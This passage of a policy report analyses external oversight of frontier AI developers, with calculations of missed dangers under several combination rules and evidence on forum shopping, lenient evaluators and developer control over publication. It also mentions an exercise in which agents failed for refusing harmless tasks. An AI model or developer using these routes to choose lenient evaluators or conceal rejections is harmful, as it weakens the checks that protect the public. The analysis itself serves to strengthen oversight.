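False alarms increase for the same reason. If each of two overseers objects to an acceptable system with probability f, and these errors have the same correlation ρ, the chance that at least one objects is f + f(1 − f)(1 − ρ). With f = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the false alarm rate rises from 10% with one overseer to 14.5% with two, and the overseers disagree on 9% of acceptable systems.

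Most disagreements may well concern acceptable systems, because there are more of them. If 50 of 1,000 systems were dangerous, the two overseers would disagree about 8 of the dangerous systems and about 86 of the acceptable ones. The second overseer would prevent four dangerous releases and wrongly stop about 43 acceptable ones, so a developer would be right to complain that most of the objections it added were mistaken. Ignoring the cost of the overseer itself, using it would still be worthwhile if a dangerous release did more than about 11 times as much harm as wrongly stopping an acceptable one.

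### "Any can stop" and "majority of three"

A combination rule turns several verdicts into one decision. Under "any overseer can stop release", one objection is enough, while "majority of three" requires two. The table compares the two rules for overseers who each miss 20% of dangerous systems and object to 10% of acceptable ones.

| Rule | Dangers missed, ρ = 0 | False alarms, ρ = 0 | Dangers missed, ρ = 0.5 | False alarms, ρ = 0.5 |
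|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Two, any can stop | 4% | 19% | 12% | 14.5% |
| Three, any can stop | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 15.2% | 6.4% |

The correlation between pairs of overseers doesn't fully determine how three behave together. The figures for ρ = 0.5 are based on the assumption that the three decide as if they were one person in half of all cases and err independently in the other half.

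With unrelated errors, letting any of three overseers stop a release almost eliminates missed dangers, but it also stops more than a quarter of acceptable systems. A majority vote is better than a single overseer on both counts, though it misses 13 times as many dangers as the stricter rule. At ρ = 0.5 the rules differ much less. Adding a third overseer who can stop the release then reduces missed dangers only from 12% to 10.4%, while false alarms rise by about 4 points. (The reverse rule, that one approval is enough, would let through more dangerous systems than a single overseer and encourage forum shopping.)

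A majority vote can overrule a valid finding, a weakness the table doesn't show. If one evaluator demonstrates a way around a model's safeguards, two others who failed to find it have not refuted the demonstration. Outvoting that evaluator would discard the kind of finding that evaluators with different methods are hired to produce. A vote makes more sense when all three judge the same evidence, for example to decide whether a company's security is adequate. When one evaluator demonstrates a danger, it would be better to let that evaluator stop the release until someone has tried to reproduce the result. That would keep most of the protection of the "any can stop" rule, and a false alarm would delay the release by days rather than cancel it.

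### State and federal bank supervisors

The calculations assume that overseers are equally strict and differ only in their errors. Evidence from American banking suggests that some overseers are consistently stricter than others, even under identical rules.

Banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor. After a 1994 law, many of these supervisors took turns examining the same bank every 12 or 18 months, to spare it two examinations in one year. Each examination ended with a rating from 1 (best) to 5. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used ratings from 1996 to 2010 to compare state and federal supervisors. Because the timetable decided who examined the bank, neither kind of supervisor should have systematically arrived when banks were in worse shape. Without such a timetable, the comparison would ordinarily be misleading, because banks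 can choose their supervisors through their charters, and riskier banks may choose differently.

Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors upgraded banks more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Banks reported more bad loans, held more capital relative to their risks and earned lower returns under federal supervision, apparently because federal examiners made them acknowledge and correct problems.

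States whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones also had more bank failures, and winding up their failed banks cost more. Banks there were less likely to repay the government aid they had received during the financial crisis. These are correlations between states, and a weak local economy could cause both leniency and failures. But a larger gap between a bank's two supervisors also predicted that the bank would later get into severe trouble. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and to shortages of money and skilled staff. They found no support for explanations based on corruption or supervisors' hopes of getting jobs at banks.

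The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), objected to an earlier draft. It said that state and federal examiners share information and discuss ratings, so their examinations are not truly separate. It also denied that a harsher rating must be correct, and called the tension between chartering authority and deposit insurer productive and intentional. The association was defending its members, but it was right that a difference in strictness does not by itself show who is correct. Its point about coordination may strengthen the main finding, since supervisors who consult each other should give more similar ratings.

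A second overseer is useful only if it sometimes disagrees with the first, but disagreement doesn't guarantee that it is useful, because the second may just be more lenient. Suppose a strict overseer misses 10% of dangerous systems, and a lenient one misses those same systems and another 10%. They disagree about that additional 10%. Adding the strict overseer to the lenient one would catch all of these systems, but adding the lenient one to the strict one would catch nothing new.

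AI evaluators would probably disagree more than bank supervisors did, and learn more slowly from their disagreements, because they lack a common rating scale and have seen few disasters against which to check their verdicts. Bank supervisors shared a scale, had decades of experience and could later see which banks failed. The parallel with banking is closer when it comes to local interests. An overseer may hesitate to object to an AI company if its state or country depends on that company for jobs and taxes.

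### Public disagreements about AI models

In the clearest recent dispute, CAISI (2026) concluded in May that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. Results from its developer, DeepSeek, implied a gap of about two months.

The two sides had mostly used different tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science benchmark to rule out errors in its own setup. It also found that V4 scored 97% on a mathematics competition, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92%. But on a private CAISI benchmark that asks models to rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. One good reason to trust private tests more is that developers can't train models on questions they have never seen. But DeepSeek could not inspect those questions for flaws, and CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese competitor. CAISI committed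 to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them because of V4's results, but it still decided which skills to include.

A third organization, the research group Epoch AI, reached an estimate close to CAISI's when it addressed a similar question. Both compared Chinese models with American ones, and Epoch AI put the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to 14. That average is one month less than CAISI's estimate. Epoch AI also compared models whose weights anyone can download, such as V4, with closed models. It found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, which is four months less than CAISI's estimate.

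Outside evaluators seem to rarely disagree in public about the safety of the same frontier model. They may simply agree, but they also seldom run the same test and can't always publish what they find. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies it studied, on capabilities or safety, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That may have made the companies more willing to take part, but it also made disagreements between evaluators harder to see.

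### Evidence or verdict

Conflicting findings can impose incompatible duties on a developer. In the 2025 exercise on fraud and leaks, an agent failed if it carried out a harmful task or refused a harmless one. An overseer who worries mainly about misuse may demand more refusals, while one who worries about reliability may demand fewer. The developer can try to satisfy both by making the model better at distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones, but in the short run it may have to disappoint one of them. If both overseers have legal powers, the developer could be penalized either way.

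Conflicting verdicts can also confuse the public, because companies and critics can each quote the evaluator who supports their view. For example, they could cite GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon as either 11 hours or more than 270 hours. People who hear both figures may conclude that nobody really knows, and then ignore a well-founded warning.

One response is to treat conflicting findings as evidence rather than verdicts. OpenAI's playbook distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. The network likewise warned that its February 2025 results did not indicate whether any model was fit for release. On this view, conflicting evaluations are no more alarming than two conflicting medical tests. A doctor considers what each test measures and how often it errs, and may order a third.

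This works well for conflicts over measurements, questions and evidence, where a careful reader can often reconcile the results. It works less well when overseers disagree about how much risk is acceptable, because evidence can't determine which of them a developer should obey. Unlike a patient with one doctor, a developer may also have several overseers who each claim the final say. The most practical arrangement is probably to let many evaluators publish findings but require one body to decide and explain why. Evaluators would help by publishing their settings, the question they asked and the result that would have changed their minds, which would also make selective quotation easier to expose.

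The American proposals differ on what that body should be. Fathom explains that under the draft Great American AI Act, an IVO that found an imminent threat would notify federal and state attorneys general, who could ask a court to intervene. A court would at least have to hear both sides when evaluators disagreed, but judges would need expert help, perhaps from a panel, and might take longer than the few weeks before a release. Anthropic would let the government block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role, so the developer would presumably decide which evaluator to believe.

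## How developers gain by choosing their evaluator

A developer can improve its chances of a good report without improving its model by picking a favourable evaluator. This is called forum shopping, a term from law, where plaintiffs sometimes look for the most sympathetic court. It can work even if every evaluator is honest. Forum shopping may also make evaluators less strict if they need developers' business.

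### What a developer can choose

The most obvious evaluator for a developer to choose is its auditor. The Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, it does not specify who decides which firms qualify. A developer can therefore ask several firms how they would interpret "substantial compliance" and hire the one whose answer it likes best.

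A developer may also be able to choose its regulator or jurisdiction, as American banks do through their charters. An AI company that wants verification could apply in the state with the easiest criteria. This would help the company more if other states accepted the result.

The scope of a test matters too, because two equally strict evaluators may test for different things. Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would license IVOs to assess risks of their own choosing. A developer with weak safeguards against biological misuse could then hire an IVO that covers only cybersecurity, and truthfully advertise that it had passed. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a briefing on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, proposes that governments set the goals of verification and IVOs develop the technical criteria, so a developer that chose its IVO would also partly choose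 the criteria it had to meet.

Finally, a developer may control which results become public. It can invite several evaluators and cite the most favourable result, or end an engagement before the evaluator publishes anything.

Developers also have good reasons to be selective. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a pathogen should hire biologists. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists as requirements both independence from the company and expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer chose an evaluator for skill or for leniency. The difference is whether the developer would have made the same choice if it had expected a harsher report.

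It is hard to tell whether companies get more favourable verdicts by choosing their evaluator, but Lennox (2000) tried to find out for financial audits in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* Lennox estimated which reports British companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. Unfavourable reports would have been more common, which suggests that the companies' decisions helped them avoid such reports. A similar study of AI would need records of many developers changing evaluators, and the market is too young to provide them.

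### If one approval is enough

Suppose a developer may approach n evaluators and needs only one of them to pass its system. If each has a miss rate of m and their errors are unrelated, all n object to a dangerous system with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The probability that at least one passes it is therefore

P(at least one pass) = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

The table shows results for m = 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The figures for ρ = 0.5 depend on the same assumption as those in the earlier table of combination rules.

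| Evaluators available | Dangerous systems passed, ρ = 0 | Acceptable systems refused, ρ = 0 | Dangerous systems passed, ρ = 0.5 | Acceptable systems refused, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Two | 36% | 1% | 28% | 5.5% |
| Three | 49% | 0.1% | 34% | 5.1% |
| Five | 67% | Almost none | 44% | 5.0% |

Every evaluator in the table is honest and just as competent as a single evaluator would be. The developer gains only because it can keep trying until one of them makes a mistake in its favour.

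Developers gain more from choosing their evaluator when the correlation between evaluators is lower. If approval from either of two evaluators is enough, the share of dangerous systems that get through is m + m(1 − m)(1 − ρ). The increase over a single evaluator is as large as the reduction when both must approve. At m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, adding a second evaluator lowers the share from 20% to 12% if both must approve, but raises it to 28% if one approval is enough. Lower correlation therefore makes oversight safer only if the developer can't discard objections.

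Trying several evaluators need not be expensive. If evaluators had a miss rate of 20%, a developer would need five audits on average to get a dangerous system passed. At $600,000 per audit, that would cost $3 million, which is little more than a day's revenue for a model that brings in $1 billion a year. If the audits ran one after another, the delay would cost more than the fees, but the developer could commission them at the same time.

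Hidden rejections also make a published pass less informative. If 5% of systems are dangerous, a pass from a single evaluator chosen in advance lowers the chance that a system is dangerous to about 1.2%. If the developer instead tries three unrelated evaluators and publishes a pass from one that approved, the chance falls only to 2.5%, and with five evaluators it falls only to 3.4%. A customer who sees one certificate can't tell how many evaluators the developer tried.

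If some evaluators are known to be lenient, a developer may not need several attempts. Suppose four evaluators miss 10% of dangerous systems and a fifth misses 60%. The average miss rate is 20%, but a developer that knows their reputations will choose the fifth first. If the fifth approves the system, the developer has no rejections to hide. Differences in leniency can persist even under identical rules, as they did between state and federal bank supervisors.

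Second opinions have a legitimate use because they can correct wrongful refusals. In the table, a single evaluator refuses 10% of acceptable systems, while a developer that can try three unrelated evaluators is almost certain to find one that passes an acceptable system. If 50 of 1,000 systems were dangerous, moving from one evaluator to three would release about 94 more acceptable systems and about 14 more dangerous ones. The change would do more harm than good if releasing a dangerous system did more than about 6.5 times as much harm as wrongly refusing an acceptable one. For the catastrophic risks that concern frontier regulators, the ratio is probably much higher.

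The calculation applies better to optional verification in California and Connecticut, where one favourable finding may help a company in court, than to a licence to release a model, which no American state requires.

### Publishing the best score

Many evaluations produce a score, not a pass or a refusal. Suppose each evaluator's score is the true value plus a bell-shaped random error, whose typical size (its standard deviation) is σ. If the errors have correlation ρ, part of each error is common to all evaluators and part is unique to each. The unique part has standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). By publishing only the highest score, the developer picks the largest of the unique errors, so the published score is too high on average by

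inflation = σ√(1 − ρ) × c

where c is about 0.56 for two evaluators, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. If σ is 5 points, the best of five scores is inflated by 5.8 points at ρ = 0, 4.1 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.8 at ρ = 0.9.

In the joint test of Llama-3.1, the highest of the three institutes' scores on the reading test was 4.9 points above their average, so a developer advertising reliability would have gained by publishing it alone. On a test of dangerous skills, it would prefer the lowest score, which is 4.5 points below the average. The spread came from deliberate differences in method rather than chance, but a developer could exploit it in the same way.

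Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) developed the theory for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. In their model, rating agencies make honest, unbiased estimates of an asset's quality, and the issuer sees several ratings before deciding which to disclose. For simple assets the ratings are nearly the same, so issuers gain little by choosing among them. For complex assets the ratings differ enough that issuers start shopping, and the published ratings become too favourable even though no agency inflates its ratings. More competition between agencies makes the bias worse.

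The result depends on investors taking the published rating at face value. An investor who knew the issuer had picked the best of three ratings could subtract the expected inflation. This correction would be difficult for frontier AI, because outsiders often don't know how many evaluators a developer approached, and the evaluators' methods change too quickly for anyone to estimate σ well.

### Evaluators who need repeat business

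The discussion so far assumes that shopping doesn't change how evaluators behave, but an evaluator that knows its clients can leave has a reason to be more lenient. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models both shopping and leniency. Rating agencies can understate risk to attract business, issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors trust whatever they read. An agency inflates its ratings when the fees it gains outweigh the expected damage to its reputation. Competition can make matters worse because issuers can turn to a second agency. Inflation is also more likely in booms and when investors are more trusting.

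In a simplified case, an evaluator has k equally valuable clients and would certainly lose one by writing a harsh report. A lenient report keeps that client, but the evaluator loses all k if its leniency is exposed, which happens with probability p. It therefore loses pk clients on average by being lenient and one by being honest, so it gains from leniency whenever p is less than 1/k. An evaluator with six clients would gain if the chance of exposure were below about 17%, and one with a single client would gain unless exposure were certain.

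The two effects reinforce each other. If competition raised each evaluator's miss rate from 20% to 30%, a developer that could try three evaluators with independent errors would get a dangerous system approved 66% of the time instead of 49%. Evaluators may care about more than money, and many people join nonprofits because they worry about AI. But even nonprofit evaluators need access to the developer's systems, which the developer can withdraw.

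### Credit ratings

The credit rating industry offers the best-known evidence, though it is mixed. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied Fitch's rise as a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's in the American corporate bond market. Using data from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, they compared industries in which Fitch gained market share at different rates. Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also predicted defaults less well and became less closely related to bond yields, which reflect how risky investors consider a company.

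The decline in accuracy matters because higher ratings alone could mean that companies had become safer. But Fitch might have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries, found no relationship between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings, and concluded that competition had not inflated them. Their result considerably weakens the case for rating inflation, at least for ordinary corporate bonds.

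Ratings shopping may be rare among corporate bonds, because investors can read a company's accounts and the large agencies rate most big issuers whether or not the issuer wants another rating. The mortgage-based securities behind the 2008 financial crisis were more complex, and their issuers had more freedom to choose an agency. Kalkar and colleagues cite them as a warning for AI, since a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency could take its securities to another.

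Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) tested that account in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, using collateralized debt obligations, securities built from pools of debt. Securities with top ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those with only one top rating, the opposite of what would be expected if issuers had kept the better of two ratings. When one agency's model was more lenient, the other tended to adjust its rating upwards, beyond what its model supported. The evidence points more to agencies matching each other's leniency than to issuers hiding bad ratings.

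A rule requiring two favourable reports on an AI system would therefore not be reliable protection if the developer chose both evaluators. The parallel is imperfect because rating agencies used a common scale and rated thousands of securities, so each could easily see when a competitor was more generous, whereas AI evaluators publish few comparable verdicts. But investors learned within a few years which securities had defaulted, while dangerous AI capabilities may be harder to recognize even in hindsight.

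### Vehicle emissions and hip implants

Competition had a clearer association with leniency in vehicle emissions testing. In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their vehicle. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing a vehicle, which explains why they risked being lenient. Passing a car that should fail is illegal, so the higher pass rates did not just reflect legitimate differences in judgement.

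The size of the study makes the pattern convincing, although garages didn't acquire competitors at random, and drivers in busy areas may own different cars. The comparison with AI is strongest on incentives, because drivers wanted a certificate more than an accurate measurement, and developers may feel the same about some audits. But a garage tests many cars with standard equipment and loses little money when one driver leaves. A frontier evaluator may have only a handful of possible clients, so each has more influence over it.

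European medical device regulation is a closer match for the "one approval is enough" rule. Manufacturers paid private organizations called notified bodies to certify higher-risk devices, and a certificate from any one of them opened the whole EU market. In 2012 the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tested this system. Reporters posed as representatives of a foreign manufacturer and offered notified bodies a fictitious hip implant that closely resembled one already withdrawn as dangerous. According to Cohen's *How a Fake Hip Showed Up Failings in European Device Regulation* (2012), they found bodies willing to help get it approved, including one that said it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients.

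The reporters went looking for lenient certifiers, so their findings don't show how common these were. But a manufacturer with a dangerous implant would have searched the same way and needed only one. The implant never reached patients, and a later stage of certification might have exposed it. The EU adopted stricter rules for notified bodies in 2017, so the investigation describes an older system. It is still relevant to AI because some certifiers were prepared to overlook serious problems even though they had expertise, official status and no shares in the manufacturer.

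### Who chooses AI evaluators now

Developers mostly choose their own evaluators. The six companies in the White House accord are to hire their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

Under an arrangement between Anthropic and Accenture announced on 18 September 2026, embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, are to test models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

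Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In an earlier agreement, the two companies formed a joint business group to sell AI services to large companies and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Evaluators who reported that Claude was unsafe could damage a business that their employer was building.

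This doesn't prove that the evaluation will be lenient. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it can survive without Anthropic, and as a large customer it has some bargaining power. It also has other clients who would object if it recommended an unsafe product. But a company's total revenue can be a poor guide to the incentives of the people who write the report. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled Enron's account depended on it far more than the firm as a whole did. Andersen failed to stop the fraud that destroyed both companies.

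In October, Anthropic started giving employee-like access to METR, which accepts no payment for risk assessments. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators could provide a useful mix of skills, but it would also give the company more reports to choose from if it could decide which to publicize.

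### Disputes over publication

An evaluator's right to publish limits this kind of selection. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies privately sought significant control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors.

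One proposal for protecting trade secrets was to stop evaluators from being embedded at two laboratories at once. This might do little harm if it applied only to individuals, but if it applied to entire firms, it could leave a small evaluator with a single client. That would make the evaluator easier to influence, because in the calculation above an evaluator with one client gains from leniency unless exposure is certain.

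Anthropic and OpenAI changed their positions during the talks. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both still wanted strict control over what evaluators published on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's negotiations with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it made large cuts.

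Supervising new firms at first may prevent honest mistakes. But these firms also have the least reputation to lose and the most to gain from a second contract, so their reports already need the most scrutiny, and these are the reports the company has the most control over.

METR's terms with Anthropic are better. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architectures (Sizov, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»*). METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified.

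METR could freely share the highest-level conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it. METR was at least free to tell readers about this limitation.

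### What evaluators leave out

METR has been unusually frank about how its relationships with companies affect its work. In its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, a company could withdraw without public disclosure at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. None of the four had the right to approve the final report, but METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". METR says it made these choices partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

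The evaluator may apply a higher standard to unflattering claims than to flattering ones. Leaving out a weak and marginal criticism is often good editing, but under an uneven standard such omissions could make the report too favourable overall, even if every sentence in it is true.

Developers can also withhold information from an assessor. In a LessWrong post, Buck, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses how the assessor should respond. If it makes a best guess, any developer doing worse than the assessor would guess gains by staying silent. If it assumes the worst, its scores become less credible, and companies can tell their staff that the assessor doesn't know what it is talking about. Some Google DeepMind employees reacted in roughly this way when AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating for disclosing little.

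In theory, readers could discourage developers from withholding their scores. Suppose four developers deserve safety scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and readers assume that a silent developer is average and deserves a 5. The developers with 6 and 8 disclose their scores. Readers then realize that the silent ones must average 3, so the developer with 4 discloses too, leaving only the worst one silent. But this works only if readers know who had the chance to disclose, which they don't if a developer can leave an assessment without anyone finding out.

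No public evidence shows that an AI developer has chosen an evaluator because it expected a lenient verdict, or dropped one because of a harsh verdict. Developers do have the opportunity, because they choose their evaluators, sometimes pay them, and have some influence over what they publish. Anthropic's choice of METR doesn't look like an attempt to find a lenient evaluator, since METR publicly discusses the limits of its access. But such attempts could succeed without leaving much evidence, especially under confidential contracts. The shortage of qualified evaluators probably limits the practice for now, because it makes switching difficult.

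### Could reputation keep evaluators strict?

Supporters of a market for verification expect competition to improve standards. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* predicts a "race to the top", in which companies earn a seal of approval that gives them an advantage over competitors because customers see it as a sign of safety. Independent verification organisations would lose their licences if they lost their independence, and models would lose their certification if they no longer met the standard. Evaluators could also compete by finding better methods, which a single government laboratory might be slow to adopt.

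The argument is plausible, and Bae and colleagues found that competition doesn't always inflate ratings. A careful developer may well prefer a strict evaluator, since a seal that everyone can get would not distinguish it from its competitors. But the briefing presents no evidence that a race to the top would happen, and such a race requires several conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks.

Customers have to be able to tell strict evaluators from lenient ones. Suppose an evaluator reviews 20 systems a year and 5% are dangerous, or one a year on average. A strict evaluator that misses 10% of dangerous systems would miss one about every ten years, while a lenient one that misses 30% would miss one about every three years. Even if each miss became public immediately, it could take many years to tell the two evaluators apart, and by then their staff and the models would have changed. Licensing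 authorities could learn faster by giving evaluators test cases with known answers.

The people who rely on the verdict also need to care about its accuracy and have some influence over which evaluator the developer uses. An insurer that pays for the damage a dangerous system causes has a strong reason to insist on a strict evaluator. A business customer that only needs a certificate for its files has much less reason to. People harmed by a cyberattack may have no relationship with the developer, and so can't take their business elsewhere.

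Finally, the evaluator has to stand to lose more if its leniency is exposed than it gains from being lenient. That is more likely if it has many clients, if others can examine its evidence, and if the licensing authority can punish poor work as well as financial conflicts of interest. An authority that checks only whether an IVO is independent of industry would let an honest but undemanding IVO keep operating, and developers would have good reason to choose it.

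## Spreading scarce expertise over several bodies

A developer can choose among evaluators only if several qualified ones exist, and so far there are few. Founding more might make each of them worse, because few people can evaluate frontier systems and an evaluation needs a team with a certain mix of skills. A new body has to take these people from existing ones, which, on this argument, leaves several weak overseers instead of one strong one.

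### When splitting a strong body helps

Suppose one strong body misses 10% of dangerous systems. A government splits it into two bodies that each miss 20%, and lets either of them stop a release. The formula for joint misses gives 0.04 + 0.16ρ as the share of dangerous systems that gets past both, where ρ is the correlation between the two bodies' misses. That share is 4% at ρ = 0 and 12% at ρ = 0.5. It equals the strong body's 10% at ρ = 0.375, so the split helps only if the correlation is lower than that.

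The threshold depends heavily on how much weaker the halves are.

| Miss rate of each half | The split catches more dangers if ρ is below |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.375 |
| 25% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.05 |

Halving the staff may more than double the miss rate. Suppose every examiner has the same chance of noticing a danger, independently of the others. If the whole staff misses 10% of dangers, half of it misses √0.10, or about 32%, and two such halves together miss 10% again, so the split gains nothing even at ρ = 0. The halves do better only if people in a large team partly repeat each other's work, for example because a manager commits everyone to the same approach. That seems plausible, but it is an assumption about how evaluators work.

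The split also causes more false alarms. If the strong body objects to 5% of acceptable systems and each half objects to 10%, at least one half objects to 14.5% of them when ρ = 0.5 and 19% when ρ = 0.

However, the example assumes that the strong body always does its job. It could lose its funding or its access to a developer, or give in to political pressure. If there is a 5% chance that a body is not working when a dangerous system arrives, the strong body's effective miss rate rises from 10% to 14.5%. The combined miss rate of the two halves at ρ = 0.5 rises only from 12% to about 13%, assuming that they break down independently. A small risk of complete failure is therefore enough to make the two halves the better choice, which may be the best reason to have more than one body even when their errors are fairly similar.

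### The size of the pool

METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that more than a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluating models, and contrasts them with the thousands of people at Anthropic. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that in October six METR staff were to receive employee-like access. If each of the six companies in the White House accord took six people, they would need 36, about as many as METR employs.

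CAISI's operational budget of $15 million would pay for about 33 people at the $460,000 per person that AVERI's budget implies. Government salaries are probably lower, but CAISI also has to pay for computing. AVERI doesn't conduct audits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that more countries have set up government-backed institutes for AI safety or security; each new institute has to recruit.

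New rules will add to the demand. Besides the audits under the White House accord and in Illinois, a Massachusetts bill, which was in conference in November, would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. If it covered the six companies in the accord, it would create about 24 jobs a year. If each job took two auditors three months, as in the pilot proposed for comprehension audits, 12 people could do them all. Adding a second independent evaluator for every job would double that to 24 people.

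Those are small numbers for a profession, so headcount alone may not be the main obstacle. The difficulty is the range of skills a team needs. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team has to include the same roles as the development team. If no auditor understands a role, nobody can audit the people who perform it.

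*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) in the United States, gives a less demanding list. The 15 professionals and experts interviewed for it broadly agreed that people who check AI systems need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each. Even this shorter list creates a problem if one of the skills is very rare. Suppose twelve people can fill most of the roles in an audit twice over, but only one of them understands how developers reward models during training. If they were split into two bodies of six, one body would be unable to examine the training.

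Closer access also needs more labour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough. A model can cause harm inside the company long before then, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. To examine all this, evaluators have to stay at one company for months, during which they are not available to another. Apollo Research has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning seems right.

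Evaluators are already struggling to keep up, partly because developers give them days instead of weeks and partly because their tests become outdated. Many frontier models now get high scores on routine cybersecurity tests, and Cisco built a new one for its own models because it had no better way to measure them, according to Axios. If several small bodies each had to replace their tests every few months, they might have little time left to run them. They could share the new tests, but then their errors would be more alike.

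### Why the errors may stay correlated

A low ρ is hard to achieve if two bodies recruit from the same pool. Kalkar and colleagues cite *Going pro?* for the finding that qualified evaluators are few and overlap heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the evaluators those companies hire. They also quote a September 2026 CDT report in which Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company employees. The two groups often share professional networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI's dangers, and the report warns of an ideological "monoculture".

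METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The funding of METR and AVERI also overlaps. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which was funded by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also funds AVERI, according to Fortune.

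Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds the same names recurring across the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations. For example, a METR board member and former chief operating officer was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman adds that many members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. There are exceptions, including CDT, a forum member that wants the forum broadened.

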